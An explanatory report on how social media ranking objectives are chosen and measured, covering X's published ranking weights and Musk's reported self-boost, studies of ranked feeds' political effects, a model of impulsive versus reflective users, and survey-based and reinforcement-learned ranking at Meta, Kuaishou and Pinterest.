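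The businessman Frank McCourt, an unsuccessful bidder for TikTok, proposed changing its objective from holding users' attention to encouraging more intentional actions. According to the lawsuit, his group offered $20 billion, $6 billion more than the winning investors paid, and the administration refused to consider the offer.

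## Twitter and X: published weights and a controlling owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, took it private and renamed it X the following July. He controls the company and has one of its most popular accounts, so he has a personal interest in what the feed promotes. Twitter published the weights of its ranking formula in 2023, and X published a new set in August 2026. Outsiders can therefore compare Musk's choice of metric with the more direct interventions he has reportedly made.

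### The 2023 formula

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of its recommender's code. Musk expected the release to be "incredibly embarrassing at first" but to lead to better recommendations and win users' trust, according to TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*. The code did not include the weights, because engineers changed them often and stored them separately, but Twitter listed them in another file. Narayanan wrote in his commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published such a ranking formula before.

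These were the main weights:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Most of these figures appear in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the same values for likes and replies. However, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gave a reply the weight of 27 reposts, twice the figure in the table. This may be a mistake, since a reply's weight of 13.5 is 27 times that of a like, or the figure may come from an earlier version of the file, which Twitter updated soon after the release.

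Narayanan found two things in the formula encouraging. Negative feedback had a large weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want. The formula also seemed to ignore how long people paused on a post. He approved because ranking by such involuntary behaviour promotes trashy posts that people stare at but would never share.

The weight of 75 is less reassuring, because it made a predicted exchange between a reader and the author count 150 times as much as a predicted like, whether the exchange was likely to be friendly or hostile.

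### What weights leave out

Twitter did not release the models that make the predictions these weights apply to. Narayanan explained that releasing them would violate users' privacy, since the models learn from records of what people did. He considers the data much more important than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Twitter also withheld the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts, although these models can quietly reduce a post's reach.

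Even people who read the published material disagreed about what it meant. Social Media Today described the weights as out of 100, which is impossible if one of them is −369. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a collection of early reactions, includes a reading in which a like gets a boost of 30, a repost 20 and a reply 1. This nearly reverses the order in the table, probably because Twitter's code contained more than one ranking stage.

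It is hard to infer from a number in the code how much it affects users. For example, Twitter multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, its paid service, by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean those posts would get two to four times the reach, because reach depends on which posts compete for each place and how users respond.

Evidence from real feeds supports his caution. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed feeds that other researchers had collected from 806 US users in February 2023 for an audit of whether Twitter showed people what they said they wanted. The data included each user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. Ranking changed the visibility of Blue subscribers no differently from that of unverified accounts. A reader who knew only the published multiplier would have expected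 subscribers to have a clear advantage, although Twitter may have changed the multiplier in the month between the data collection and the code release.

### Musk's own posts

In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Joe Biden. About 80 engineers worked on the problem. According to the report, they let Musk's posts bypass the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000.

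Efstratiou and colleagues studied feeds from 11 to 27 February, which cover the period of the reported change. They balanced the sample politically by matching 188 right-leaning users with 188 left-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Posts from Biden's official account, the second most widely seen, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones. This comparison can't show whether Musk's gain came from a special multiplier or from the ordinary effect of ranking a popular author's posts, but no other leading account gained nearly as much.

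The code that Twitter published in March contained a label called "author_is_elon", along with labels for Republican and Democratic authors. Engineers could have used these labels to monitor how a change affected each group, so the labels do not prove that the ranking favoured anybody. But if monitoring was their purpose, engineers were checking how changes affected the owner's account in particular.

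In 2024 Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology and Mark Andrejevic of Monash University looked for a second intervention by tracking the engagement that Musk and other prominent accounts received during the US election year. They used statistical tests to detect abrupt changes and found one around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. Views of his posts then rose by 138 per cent and reposts by 238 per cent, more than for the comparison accounts. Graham and Andrejevic suggested that X had changed its algorithm in his favour.

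The timing makes the cause hard to establish. Trump survived an assassination attempt on the same day, and one commenter on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that Musk's posts had become important political news. Comparing Musk with other accounts controls for a general rise in interest in politics, but not for a rise in interest in Musk himself. The researchers also had only public counts for a limited number of accounts and could not see anyone's feed. The study is good evidence that Musk's reach jumped, but weak evidence of why. The evidence for the 2023 case is stronger because it combines a report from inside the company with data from users' feeds.

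### Orders and weights

A multiplier on one author can put his posts at the top of the feed even for users who have no interest in him. In an invented example, the best posts available to such a user score about 0.4 and a post by Musk scores 0.002. Multiplying his score by 1,000 raises it to 2, which puts his post first. No plausible set of weights could do this, because each weight applies to every author. Raising the weight of replies, for example, would help Musk only with users who are predicted to reply to him, and it would also help other authors who provoke replies.

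The multiplier also avoids proxy drift. If the owner wants more people to see his posts, the multiplier does that directly, and he can check the view counts. But it can't make users like what they see, and it works only for authors or posts named in advance. An owner who wants better conversations among hundreds of millions of people can't name all the relevant authors or posts, so he has to use a metric.

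An override can also affect posts it doesn't directly promote. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts Musk replied to or reposted gained more visibility in the ranked feed than other accounts. This is a correlation, and he may have picked accounts that were already doing well. The same pattern would also appear if his attention exposed them to a much larger audience and the ranking models then learned from that audience's responses.

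### The rewrite around Grok

In October 2025 Musk promised that X would delete all heuristics (hand-written rules) from its recommender and rely on Grok, the AI model developed by his company xAI. According to PPC Land, he said on 10 January 2026 that X would publish the new code within a week and update it every month with notes for developers. X published the code that month, but it mentioned no earlier update in the notes for its May release.

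The new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, adapted from the version of Grok that xAI released publicly. It processes a user's recent likes, replies, shares and other actions as a sequence and predicts what that user will do with each candidate post. When X said it had removed its hand-engineered features, it meant that engineers no longer have to specify which facts about a post might matter.

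X still chose the objective by hand, as a weighted sum of the transformer's predictions. The sum had fifteen terms in the May release, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code. X also kept several rules that adjust the scores afterwards. Because the transformer scores each post separately, which can make a feed repetitive, one rule reshuffles posts that are too similar to one another. Another can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. X said it had removed "most heuristics", which was more accurate than Musk's promise to delete them all.

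Neither the January release nor the May release included the weights used on the live site. In May X added a small, two-layer trained model so that outsiders could run the whole process, but its rankings would not match those of the much larger live system. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported doubts that the January code would help anybody understand how X worked. Musk had conceded that "the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements" but argued that users could at least watch X trying to improve it.

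X added the live weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), published on the Russian security site SecurityLab. The new release was 10 to 15 times larger than the old one and came with a tool that shows regular posters whether X has attached any labels to their account or posts. Slashdot readers pointed out that nobody outside X could confirm that it runs the published code. Musk had already promised in July to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review and to invite outsiders to check it against the live servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Such a check would also be the best way to rule out a hidden multiplier for the owner.

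Comparing the two sets of weights shows what changed. The table applies both sets to two invented posts, one a joke and the other an insult to the user's political party, assuming that the predictions for each post stay the same.

| Action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight | Joke: chance | Insult: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
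| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | None reported | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| **Score with 2023 weights** | | | **0.09** | **0.39** |
| **Score with 2026 weights** | | | **0.06** | **−0.01** |

In 2023 the insult would have scored over four times as much as the joke. With the weights of August 2026, the insult's score is negative, and X places such posts below all those with positive scores. That negative score depends on the model predicting that one user in 2,000 would report the insult. If it predicted one in 10,000, the insult would score 0.08 and still score higher than the joke. Only someone with the trained model can tell which case is more typical.

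### Rewarding replies

The weights for replies encouraged users to provoke people. When X published its code in January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised readers who wanted more reach to leave "hooks" that invite replies and to be "slightly contrarian". Publishing the formula made this simple form of proxy drift easier.

Users' behaviour had the same effect. The Stanford-led study of X's feed collected posts shown to 715 US users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in them with those the users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but disproportionately influenced what users saw next. People replied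 to posts that angered them, and the system showed them more posts like those. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since accepted this explanation.

In July 2026, X began to give extra weight to a predicted reply when the post was an original one by a mutual follow of the user. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that the algorithm had lacked data on which users follow each other, so users saw fewer of their friends in their replies and the reply section came to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

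In August, Bier described this as a "15x boost" that had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. But JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the normal weight of 5, which makes the weight 20, or four times as large. If a user has a 0.02 chance of replying to a post, the reply term is worth 0.40 when a friend wrote the post and 0.10 when a stranger did. Provocative posts by strangers keep their old score, but more posts by friends can now outrank them.

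A fourfold increase in one term could still have had a large effect if many posts had similar ranking scores. Bier did not define ragebait or give details of any test, so outsiders cannot check the tenfold fall. X exercised real control when it noticed a fault in its metric and corrected it with a single weight. But the high weight on replies had been public since 2023, and the Stanford data predates the correction by nearly two years.

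### Time that users do not regret

Musk has said the feed should maximise "unregretted user-seconds". In January 2025 he complained that X was promoting too much negativity, which increased the total time people spent but not the unregretted time. The objective is sensible and close to YouTube's "valued watchtime", which YouTube estimated from surveys, but X has no direct record of regret. X's code also has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed, but its published weights do not show that the answers affect the ranking.

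In October 2026 Musk announced two changes that would bring the ranking closer to measuring time. X was improving its predictions of how long a user would look at a post and trying to identify posts that people read from beginning to end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained when the changes would reach users or how much they would count relative to existing signals.

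The size of the effect is uncertain. In August each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so a predicted minute of reading added 0.24 to a post's score, about as much as a 48 per cent chance of a like. For a long article, viewing time already adds more than likes usually would, and better predictions would change the order of posts even if the weight stayed the same. Finishing an article may also be a better sign of interest than replying to it, because an angry user can reply after reading one sentence.

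But neither measure distinguishes time well spent from time that users regret. Narayanan's warning about posts that people can't help staring at applies to viewing time, and people also read infuriating posts to the end. These changes move X towards the metric that YouTube had found insufficient by 2015.

### Political effects

In April 2022, before he bought Twitter, Musk wrote that the platform had to be politically neutral to deserve public trust. Several studies have since found that the ranked feed favoured the right, but their explanations differ.

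The tendency predates Musk's ownership. Twitter researchers, working with academics, compared a ranked feed with a chronological one in an experiment on about 2 million users. In results published in 2022, they found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

Efstratiou and colleagues found the same advantage for right-leaning accounts in the February 2023 feeds of users of every political affiliation. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feeds belonged to news organisations, including the New York Times, CNN and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten of the ranked feeds, where several right-wing commentators took their place. But the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk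 had interacted with it. This suggests that the system rewarded provocation and closeness to the owner, and that right-leaning accounts had more of both, so a politically neutral formula could still produce a slanted feed.

*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often 436 politicians from eight parties posted with how often they appeared in X's default feed. The feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Politicians from the centre-left SPD, the centre-right CDU and the Greens appeared less often than their share of posts would suggest. Differences in likes and reposts explained part of the gap, but party affiliation also had an effect that the study could not explain. That effect might reflect a deliberate preference or something the researchers could not measure, such as how many replies X's models predicted from each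 user.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether the feed changes users' opinions, which the evidence above does not show. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, the researchers paid US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand. The table gives the change in percentage points for people assigned to switch feeds, compared with similar people assigned to keep the feed they already used.

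| Outcome | From chronological to ranked | From ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

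All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Turning the ranking on moved people's views on current issues towards conservative positions, but did not change their party allegiance or their hostility to the other side. Turning it off had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed.

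This affects how to interpret the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found that turning off the ranking had no effect on political attitudes. Most participants had already used a ranked feed for years, so its effects may have persisted throughout the test. This persistence also limits what an owner can repair. If X removed every political slant from its ranking tomorrow, users would still see posts from the accounts they had followed because of the slant.

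The experiment has limits. Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, and people who turn off the default may respond differently from those who keep it. It also compares ranking with no ranking, so it can't show the effect of optimising for a different metric. It took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, when he already owned the company but had not yet taken such an open political role.

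X has replaced its ranker since these studies collected their data, and the new one makes deliberate bias harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued that earlier code had revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The new ranker is a transformer, which can learn a political slant from users' engagement even if no line of code mentions a party or a person.

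## Ranking by what users say they want

YouTube and Facebook began asking users for their opinions after data on users' behaviour proved misleading. An owner could go further and rank by what users say they want. How much this helps depends on why users' behaviour differs from their wishes and how well a company can measure those wishes.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

The difference can arise even without greed, which critics often blame because most platforms earn more when people stay longer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that aims only to make its users happy. It can still fail, because it sees what users do but not what they value. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have been hoping that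 somebody would take the bowl away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and if so the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place.

After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

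On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p). This gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term with p makes the session longer but reduces its value. In this invented example, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Items watched | Value to the user |
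|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Better | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 5 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The better feed and the more tempting feed both lengthen the session from five items to six. A test of session length would show a 20 per cent gain for each, and a well-meaning owner would release either one, although the tempting feed makes the user worse off. A visit to the last feed would last eight items and be worth −0.5, so the reflective self stays away.

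An owner who kept making the feed more tempting would therefore see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if only temptation varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net value.

Retention is a better guide than session length in this model, because the reflective self controls whether the user comes back. But it gives little warning, since the modelled user keeps visiting while the value falls from 2.5 to 0.2. Real users differ, so some would leave earlier, and a long holdout test might detect the decline.

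More temptation isn't always bad. If the more tempting feed also raised the value of each item from 1.5 to 1.8, the session would be worth 3.0, as much as a session with the better feed. Engagement can also mislead when nobody is tempted. Suppose the items are worth only 1.2 each, but the user needs ten of them to get what they came for. The session is then twice as long as the original but worth 2.0 instead of 2.5. Goodrow's ten-minute video about tying a bow tie could have this effect on a viewer who only wants to learn the knot.

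Maximising engagement works well when no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. Whether a platform's content meets those conditions cannot be determined from session lengths alone. There is some evidence that personalisation benefits people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on travel recommendations, cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers over a standard bestseller list, though the gains were uneven.

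The model also relies on the debatable judgement that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real ones. Someone who planned to watch for ten minutes and happily watched for an hour is not obviously worse off. And the model assumes that users can predict what a visit will be worth to them.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out which kind of feed it has by asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In the example, the gap is zero items for the better feed and one item for the more tempting one. But they warn against making this gap the new metric, because a user who never visits has no unwanted time.

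### Training the feed by refusing

Users may know that the feed learns from them and try to teach it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to such users. For example, someone may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Their reflective self decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive self decides how long to continue.

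Suppose this user listens to the singer for ten minutes on average and to calm music for four. An algorithm that maximises listening time will prefer the singer unless the user turns the singer down more than 60 per cent of the time. Each refusal means less enjoyment now but better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest end up with the feed that suits the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that even a small extra signal, such as a button that takes one click and gives no immediate benefit, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

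Many platforms already have buttons for rejecting posts, but few people use them. Most of the companies at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that at most a few per cent of people on their platforms used any ranking control other than following accounts. On Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5 per cent as common as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook used them in 2022 to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, its "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3 per cent and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

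### What Twitter's users said

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalysed these users' feeds.

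Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was and whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and said how it made them feel about their opponents.

The table shows the differences between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

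| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

One of the hypotheses Milli and colleagues registered in advance was that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety.

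Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. For political posts, then, the company's metric conflicted with what users said they wanted, as can happen in the two-selves model. For posts in general, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, so the audit doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want.

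The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

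This result complicates the idea that people like divisive posts on impulse but not on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast it with Agan and colleagues' study of Facebook, where ranking by engagement favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. People may want to overcome their bias towards their own race or religion but not towards their own party. If so, an owner who wants political opponents to see each other's posts can't rely on ranking by what users say they want.

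The owner could add that purpose to the formula. In another version of the third feed, the researchers broke ties between posts a person wanted equally by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile posts without showing people more from their own side. But the tie-break reflected the researchers' view of what was good for society, not something the users had asked for.

The third feed is a weaker test than the main comparison. It was drawn from only about twenty posts, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking, and that pool may have lacked civil posts by political opponents that readers would have welcomed. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they had to judge every post instead of scrolling past some. The language model GPT-4 rated the posts' emotions and politics much as participants did, which makes it less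 likely that the findings on content merely reflect readers' biases.

### Use falls without ranking

A chronological feed also reflects a stated preference, since people choose which accounts to follow. Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and some of the results are public. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often.

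| Test | Change compared with the normal ranking |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time over three months |
| Twitter, a holdout group begun in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These are large effects for an industry that values gains of a fraction of a per cent, and they explain why an owner who wants retention keeps the ranking. But they don't show that users would be worse off without it. In the example above, switching to the original feed would cut the session by a sixth whether it replaced the more tempting feed or the better one, but the session's value would rise from 1.5 to 2.5 in the first case and fall from 3.0 to 2.5 in the second.

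Dropping the normal ranking also removes the terms that score posts for quality, although some of the chronological feeds still filter out bad posts. On Twitter, "marginally abusive" material made up about an 8 per cent larger share of what the chronological group viewed.

When Twitter let people opt out of the ranked feed, between 1 and 10 per cent did. People tend to leave default settings alone, so this may not mean that most of them prefer ranking. On Instagram, only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

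### From a few answers to a ranking

Item-level surveys let a company keep its ranking system and change what the system predicts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them this way. Predicted and actual answers typically have a correlation of 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

One reason is the shortage of answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its questionnaire appears on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of people shown it respond, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, these answers would have little effect because records of behaviour far outnumber them. Kuaishou therefore used the answers to train a separate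 part of the network, which learns which of two videos people are more satisfied with and passes that preference on to the main ranking.

In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one and 0.5 per cent in the other. Watch time rose by about 0.5 per cent in both, and the company's retention measure rose by 0.04 per cent.

Surveys can also help platforms avoid showing people what they dislike. *USM* (2024), a paper on TikTok's survey model, reports that dislikes fell by 2.57 per cent after the model launched, user reports by 1.75 per cent and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 per cent. TikTok was therefore using viewers' opinions by then, although the simplified formula in its leaked document had no term for them.

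The wording of a question partly determines what a survey measures. Participants in the workshop often got different results when they asked whether a post made the user angry and when they asked whether it would make other people angry. They also found it hard to get answers below four on a five-point scale. For example, "worth your time" is a low bar, so asking about it doesn't distinguish well between good videos and very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

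### Two tests at Meta

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Meta, tested a survey question designed specifically to predict retention on a large, unnamed social media platform. After a recommended video, they asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared the answers with those to two older questions, about whether the video was worth the user's time and how well it matched the user's interests. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers in 18 countries.

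Without any survey data, a model could predict with 78 per cent accuracy whether a user would come back the next day. Adding the new question raised this to 83 per cent. Neither older question made a significant difference, so a survey can measure satisfaction with a video and still do little to help predict whether the viewer returns.

Keen users could explain some of this link, as they could the link between commenting and returning. The model adjusted for past use, but a live test gives stronger evidence because it changes what people see.

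For that test, the team trained a second model to predict how users would answer about videos they had not been asked about. The ranking system raised a video's score if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76, lowered it if the chance was below 0.38, and otherwise left it alone. These were the main results after 14 days:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
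| Likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The retention gain is about three extra sessions in every 10,000, and the low end of its margin of error is close to zero. The falls in reports and rejected videos are much larger and better evidence that people disliked less of what they saw. The 2025 version presented the method as a way to capture users' long-term interests. In the final version, published in May 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues conceded that next-day returns and a 14-day test do not establish longer-run value to users.

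A deeper problem is that the question asks people to predict their behaviour rather than to say whether they approve of it. A user of the "much more tempting" feed above could honestly answer "very likely" and still wish they used the app less.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks a random sample of viewers on Reels, Facebook's short-video service, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Of the videos that Meta's older rules had identified as matching a user's interests, users agreed on only 48.3 per cent. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. It also identified 66.1 per cent of all the videos that did match, compared with 45.4 per cent for the older rules.

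Meta uses the predictions both to find candidate videos and to help calculate their final scores. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34 per cent. Meta reports that retention improved too, but does not say by how much, or how long the test ran.

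The rise in ratings confirms that the system can raise its new metric, but the ratings come from the same kind of survey that trained the model. The small fall in violations is more independent evidence of quality. The gain in retention is harder to interpret, because Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to the same question about interests did not help predict whether users returned the next day. Both findings could be right, since a whole feed of well-matched videos might bring someone back the next day even if a single one has little effect.

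### Why the surveys that last are the ones that raise retention

A survey answer is still a proxy for what users want, and the predictions used when answers are missing depend heavily on behaviour. At Meta, the survey model for Reels uses the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, along with some new features. It learns, for example, which combinations of predicted likes and watch time usually accompany a good rating. This can considerably correct the weights given to engagement. But if two videos have the same inputs and only one leaves people with regrets, the model can't distinguish between them, even with survey data.

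Companies also use behaviour to help choose their surveys. Kuaishou checked its questionnaire by confirming that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video and dissatisfied viewers less. This is a sensible way to detect random or careless answers, but it would also have counted against a survey that found a real conflict between satisfaction and engagement.

Decisions about which changes to release create a further selection effect. Suppose one survey model raises ratings by 5 per cent and sessions by 0.03 per cent, while another raises ratings by 10 per cent but lowers sessions by 0.1 per cent. A company whose main objective is retention will release the first model, even though the second improves satisfaction more. After many such decisions, satisfaction and retention will seem to rise together in the company's published results, partly because it dropped the models for which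 they did not. At the workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention, but that others did not.

Selecting this way can be defended, because people can only benefit from a feed they use, and the decision to return is usually more deliberate than the decision to watch one more video. Cunningham and colleagues note that, besides retention, platforms give weight to quality because of advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and their own ethics. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

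Platforms face a harder choice when ranking by survey answers improves the feed but reduces visits. Facebook faced that choice with its "bad for the world" model and released a weaker version.

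## Pinterest and others: letting a learned system choose the weights

A platform that adds survey answers to its ranking still has to decide how much weight to give a predicted answer relative to a predicted click or comment. At most companies, people set these weights. Pinterest, YouTube and the Chinese retailer Alibaba use a second model for part of this task, which calculates weights to serve a goal that people have stated.

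### Why companies try so few combinations

Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues reported that a company can test only a few combinations of weights against retention. Small changes in retention take many users to detect. Pinterest is a site where people save images and videos, called Pins, to themed boards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports that one change to Pinterest's ranking raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. If half of a platform's users come back in a given week, a rise of 0.1 per cent takes that share from 50 to 50.05 per cent. By the formula given for Netflix, detecting that rise takes about 7.7 million users in each group. Trying seven values for each of two weights makes 49 combinations, which would need about 376 million users. Ten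 weights with seven values each make over 280 million combinations.

The best settings also go out of date. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's Discover feed, reports that any change to the structure of the underlying models invalidates the old settings. At YouTube, engineers spent several months adjusting the numbers in the recommender's reward without finding a version that improved both the local and site-wide metrics. Wang and colleagues report that their Gemini agents found one in two weeks by changing four of the numbers.

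Workshop participants agreed that actions which take effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones. An engineer can use this rule of thumb to decide which weight should be larger, but not by how much.

### How Pinterest picks weights for each request

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that now runs on Pinterest's home feed. For each request, the feed ranks roughly 2,000 Pins by a weighted sum. Almost 90 per cent of the score comes from predictions of whether the user will save the Pin and whether they will go on to see related Pins. Pinterest used to set these two weights at 91.6 for saves and 9.1 for related Pins for every user. The new system chooses them separately for each request and leaves the other weights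 fixed.

Pinterest's system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The "state" is what Pinterest knows when the request arrives: the user's profile and long-term tastes, their recent actions, the device and the time. It includes no information about the candidate Pins, so the system can run alongside the ranking model without delaying the feed. The "action" is a pair of weights. Pinterest allows seven values between 10 and 200 for saves and seven between 1 and 30 for related Pins, which gives 49 possible pairs.

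The "reward" has two parts. The first is 1 if the user saves at least one of the Pins shown and 0 otherwise, and the second is calculated the same way for related Pins. Saving 200 Pins therefore counts no more than saving one. Pinterest did this to stop rare bursts of activity from dominating the data, but it loses some information about what people like most.

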